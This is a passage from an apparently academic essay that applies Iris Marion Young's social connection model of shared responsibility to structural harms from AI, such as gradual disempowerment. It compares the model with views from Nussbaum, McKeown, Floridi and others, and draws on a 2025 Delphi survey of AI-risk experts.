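On the arguments so far, the firm that buys accounting software probably isn't to blame for the famine, and may not even owe the victims an explanation. Still, it would be odd if a thousand firms could watch a famine develop and each decide that acting was up to someone else. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that people can share a duty to change a harmful system even if none of them is at fault for what it does.

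### Two models of responsibility

One of Young's examples is Sandy, a single mother. A developer buys the building where she rents a flat, and she has to move. She can't find anything affordable and safe near her job at a suburban shopping mall, and the waiting list for subsidised housing is two years long. She settles for a flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness.

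Herrmann (2026), in *Liability, commitment and moral responsibility*, considers each person involved. The old landlord couldn't afford to maintain all his buildings. The estate agent worked extra hours at his own cost to help Sandy, and the housing officer truthfully told her how long she would have to wait. Nobody broke the law or wished her harm.

Young calls Sandy's situation a *structural injustice*. This exists when people and institutions, each pursuing their own goals under accepted rules, together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes must also give other people power over those groups or access to abundant resources. Sandy's situation is more than bad luck because many low-paid tenants share it and other people benefit from the housing market that caused it.

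The usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the *liability model*, is to look for the particular people who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. It treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and its main purpose is to punish someone or make them pay. Young wants to keep this model for many cases, such as a factory manager hiring thugs to beat workers.

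But it has limits, as her main example, the sweatshop, shows. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Parties at several levels of the clothing trade have excuses with some truth in them. The owner of a small factory says that competition leaves no money for better ventilation. The exporters who press the owner for cheap clothes are under pressure from the big brands, and poor countries' governments say that stricter rules would drive investors away.

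Under Young's alternative, the *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. This includes shoppers, although nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular T-shirt. Convicting the factory manager doesn't release the brand or its customers from this responsibility. Most people contribute to the injustice by following the normal rules of business, so those rules are open to criticism too. A shopper who boycotts a brand alone changes nothing, so the duty is to join others in changing how the industry works. The workers share this duty because they know the factories best and have the most to gain, but they will need outside support where bosses beat or sack organisers.

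Young isn't accusing anyone of complicity, so her argument applies to the firms in the starvation case even though they have no common project. A firm may buy the software, but it has a duty to help bring about rules under which people can still eat when every other firm has bought it too.

### Who must do how much

In *Responsibility for Justice*, a book she left unfinished, Young gave four grounds for deciding how much each participant should do. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, treats them as aids to judgement that nobody can apply mechanically:

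- *Power* is the ability to influence the processes that produce the injustice.
- *Privilege* is the benefit a participant gets from them, whether or not they chose it.
- *Interest* is a participant's stake in changing things, which is usually greatest for the victims.
- *Collective ability* is access to an organisation that can already act together, such as a union or a professional association.

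Gradual disempowerment fits Young's definition of structural injustice if some people, such as the owners of AI companies, gain the influence that everyone else loses. The table covers five parties to it.

| Party | Main grounds | What it should do | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Power, privilege | Publish what it knows about how its systems replace people, and support rules that bind the whole industry | Whether it must also slow down alone, and at what cost |
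| Investor | Privilege, some collective ability | Join other shareholders in pressing for such rules, including ones that reduce returns | Whether a small shareholder owes anything, and whether selling the shares is enough |
| Regulator | Power, collective ability | Keep officials able to overrule AI, protect people's incomes and negotiate with other countries | How much growth or military strength to give up if rivals won't |
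| Firm adopting AI | Privilege, some collective ability | Keep training junior staff, and work for common standards through its trade association | Whether it must risk bankruptcy |
| Ordinary user | Interest | Vote, organise at work and support campaigns | How much time this cause deserves among many others |

Some failures of duty are clear even in the middle columns. A developer that pays lobbyists to defeat every binding rule is plainly failing in its duty, and so is a regulator that lets its staff lose the skills they need to do the work. The regulator should also be the one to set minimum standards of conduct for everyone. Young makes the same point about labour standards, which allow a decent employer to treat workers well without losing business to a worse one.

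The last column has serious gaps, though. Young admits that most of us take part in many structural injustices and can't work actively against them all. Her grounds don't determine how to rank a participant with great power and little privilege against one with the reverse, or when anyone has done enough. Guljar reports that Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli object to this indeterminacy. "Contributing" can also be read very broadly. Herrmann suggests that the estate agent may have contributed to an unjust structure by giving Sandy, who faced eviction, more unpaid help than he gave other clients in similar trouble. If such help counts as contributing to injustice, the model needs some limit on what contributing includes.

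The vagueness is a bigger problem when time is short. Sweatshop workers can press their case for decades, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, AI users who wait until the harm is obvious will have little leverage left, so they would have to act early without knowing how much action is enough.

### Can people be at fault for doing nothing?

Young had a practical reason to avoid blaming people. People who feel accused look for somebody else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. If a campaigner calls a company guilty in a meeting with one of its executives, the executive will probably spend the rest of the meeting defending it.

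Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, admired the work but rejected the idea that this duty never leads to blame. Nussbaum argues that someone who had a duty to act last year and did nothing is now at fault for that failure. Otherwise people could neglect one task after another and never be blamed, because only the next task would count. For example, a developer could promise every January to support an international agreement, never do so, and never be at fault.

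Young answered that we can criticise people for doing too little without blaming them. The philosopher Robin Zheng, whom Herrmann discusses, makes this more precise by separating *formative* criticism, which is like a teacher's comments on a draft, from *summative* criticism, which is like the final mark. Zheng thinks only formative criticism suits structural injustice. That seems right for a user who wants to help and has joined an ineffective campaign, but much too gentle for a company that has spent five years and a lot of money defeating every proposal, since such a company doesn't need advice on how to do better. Rastogi (2025) likewise argues that the duties Young calls political can still lead to moral scrutiny and even blame, using the example of two fictional people in different positions within a sweatshop system.

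Nussbaum has the stronger argument, but we can accept her point and keep Young's model. The idle developer is to blame for neglecting its share of a common task, but not necessarily for everything that happens because the whole task was left undone.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown also reintroduces blame, by dividing structural injustice into three types. In a *pure* structural injustice, the system constrains all the participants and none of them has the power to change it. An injustice is *avoidable* if powerful agents could change it but don't, and *deliberate* if they keep it going because they profit from it. According to Herrmann, McKeown's examples are climate change, homelessness and sweatshop conditions, in that order. Powerful agents can deserve blame for avoidable and deliberate injustice, while ordinary participants have only the duty that Young described. Climate change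 is a surprising example of the pure type, given that oil companies and some governments have worked to delay action. It is also awkward for Young that her favourite example, the sweatshop, is McKeown's example of the deliberate type.

Gradual disempowerment could move from one type to another. It would be pure if no government could slow AI down without its rivals' cooperation and nobody knew how to check for it. If inspectors then worked out how to verify an agreement and the leading governments still refused to sign, it would become avoidable. If AI companies paid to block the agreement to protect their profits, it would become deliberate. Powerful people have an obvious motive to insist that the problem is still pure, so it is worth asking what they have tried to do about it.

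### Sanctions without guilt

Guljar starts from the discomfort many people feel with Young's view. Punishment makes sense only when a court can identify someone who voluntarily and directly caused a harm, and structural injustice has no such person. But if everyone is let off, victims face indifference on top of the harm, and they often want some accountability as a sign that their suffering matters. The courts are also part of the problem, because the law helps create the conditions in which people can exploit others. Guljar says we can't hold all three claims together. We can, since they don't contradict one another, but they seem to leave no acceptable course of action.

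Guljar's solution is the *transformative sanction*, a coercive measure meant to disrupt an unjust structure, not to give anyone what they deserve. In one of the article's cases, Marcell, a British agency worker, can't escape insecure work although no employer has acted illegally. A transformative sanction might order employers to change their practices, make them pay towards protecting workers, and require public reports. Young's four grounds help to choose whom to sanction. Sanctioning executives who set an industry's practices might change something, whereas sanctioning a junior manager would not. A government worried about disempowerment could similarly make the largest AI developers pay into a fund for displaced workers without proving that any of them had done wrong.

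The article's main illustration doesn't quite support this. In 2013 a federal court ordered the New York Police Department to change its training, supervision and monitoring after finding that its policy of stopping and searching people in the street violated their constitutional rights. No individual officers went to prison, but the court had identified a wrongdoer before it imposed the sanction.

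Governments routinely coerce innocent people through taxes and safety rules, and justify this as a fair way to share the burdens of living together. If transformative sanctions are like that, they are easy to defend, but calling them "punitive" is misleading. If they are supposed to express condemnation, the people who receive them must have done something to deserve it. Based on Nussbaum's argument, that could be neglecting their duty to help change the system. Guljar also accepts that no global court has the authority to impose such measures on powerful states or companies, which is a serious gap if the harm would be worldwide.

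### From unfair algorithms to catastrophe

Most philosophers who have applied Young's ideas to AI are concerned with unfairness. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss an American algorithm that selected patients for extra medical help by predicting how much their care would cost. It predicted costs accurately, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were and passed over many who needed help.

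Himmelreich and Lim distinguish *attributive* responsibility, which concerns praise and blame, from *substantive* responsibility, which concerns what people have to do. Someone who accidentally spills water on your laptop isn't to blame, but should still pay for the repair. This example shows that duties can exist without blame. It is less helpful for deciding how large those duties are, because one person spilled the water and the repair has a price, while a firm in the starvation case is one contributor among thousands.

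In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) trace bias through the whole process of building medical AI. Bias can enter before anyone writes code, because projects tend to address problems that have funding and data. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a disease of similar severity that mostly affects Black people. Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone, from chief executives to ordinary citizens, shares responsibility for AI bias. They place governments and the leaders of technology companies under "power", and recommend involving marginalised groups in the choice of problems and correcting systems after release. They accept that the duty sets a goal and leaves people to choose the means.

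*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) comes closest to discussing catastrophe. It combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that everyone capable of taking part in discussion shares a duty to find common problems and help solve them. Much of the article is about the political power of a few corporations and about the people who label data for AI companies, whose long hours and poor pay resemble those in the sweatshops Young wrote about. But Buddeberg also considers the threat from military AI, and wants the law to slow development so that people don't lose control.

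Young's diagnosis applies well to catastrophe. Large harms can come from people following normal rules, and those with influence have a duty to help change the rules even if they can be excused for past harm. Some of the remedies don't fit as well. Lin and Chen recommend correcting a system after release, but this doesn't help if the system's first failure is irreversible. Patients passed over by an algorithm can describe what happened to them, but the victims of a future catastrophe may be unharmed today or not yet born.

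Buddeberg also holds that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. This is a good response to despair, since successful campaigns often look hopeless at first. But when people have only a few years to prevent a disaster, they have to ask which campaign is most likely to work, because effort spent on one can't go to the others.

A further difficulty is that Young's definition of injustice requires some people to gain while others lose, so it would not cover an accident that killed everyone. People would surely still have a duty to prevent such an accident, but that duty would need another basis, such as the duty to protect life. Young's four grounds could then help to divide the work of prevention among them.

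### Faultless responsibility

In 2016 Luciano Floridi, one of the philosophers behind "artificial evil", proposed a scheme that doesn't require injustice. In a network of people, organisations and programs, interactions that are each morally neutral can add up to something terrible. Floridi would assign *full* responsibility for the result to every agent in the network that helped to cause it, whatever they intended, unless the agent shows reason for an exception. He calls this "faultless responsibility", and it resembles strict liability in law. He also borrows from back-propagation, the method of training a neural network by passing its error backwards through the layers and adjusting the connections. Floridi aims to improve the network, since agents who know they will all have to answer for the outcome have a reason to monitor one another.

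Floridi's approach could work for a hospital, a software company and a data supplier that sign contracts and can inspect each other's work. In the starvation case, an accountant who used AI to keep her job would start with the same responsibility for a billion deaths as the head of the largest AI company. Floridi doesn't blame her, but it's hard to see what she could do about the deaths. Young's approach gives better guidance because it assigns greater duties to people with more power. It is arguably also closer to back-propagation, which adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error rather than assigning the whole error to every connection.

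### What 272 experts said

Young's model is vague partly because it leaves factual questions open, such as who can prevent a given harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put questions of this kind to 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

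The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the collapse of democracy around the world. The financial threshold is low compared with the disasters discussed so far, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage without threatening civilisation.

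The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new precautions. With "pragmatic" precautions that are worth their cost, they still put five risks above 10% and none below 5%. The table shows four of the risks they rated most severe.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
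| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

These risks overlap, so the figures should not be added together. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and that worried experts may have been more willing to take part.

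The experts then rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Responsibility covered an actor's *capability* to deal with the risk, *obligation* to take the lead on it, and *causal influence* over the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, mostly scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but they and AI users scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power and data typically scored only 2 for vulnerability and fairly low for responsibility.

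So the people with the most to lose are mostly not the ones the experts expect to act. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients depend on manufacturers and regulators. In those industries, compulsory standards and lawsuits give manufacturers strong reasons to be careful, but such pressures on AI companies are still weak or missing. Developers may also lobby for weaker regulation, and in that case developers and regulators could both fail to protect the public at the same time.

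The ratings support Young's emphasis on power, but give less support to her idea that victims should help to lead. One expert wrote that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Young could reply that asking workers to organise doesn't excuse their employers. The study's list of actors omitted investors, one of the five parties above.

Even a unanimous panel wouldn't have settled who has a moral duty to act. Each expert gave a single score for responsibility, and a 5 might mean that an actor can solve the problem, that it ought to, or that it is causing the problem. A government may be best able to prevent a harm that a company is causing, and philosophers disagree about whether that ability creates a duty. The experts know a lot about what actors can do and what they cause, but expertise in AI risk doesn't give anyone special authority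 on what actors ought to do. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is "largely normative", so more data wouldn't resolve it. The panel also didn't represent the people at risk, since 79% of it came from Europe or North America. If Young is right that the people worst affected by a system understand it in ways that others don't, they should have a say in deciding who owes them what.
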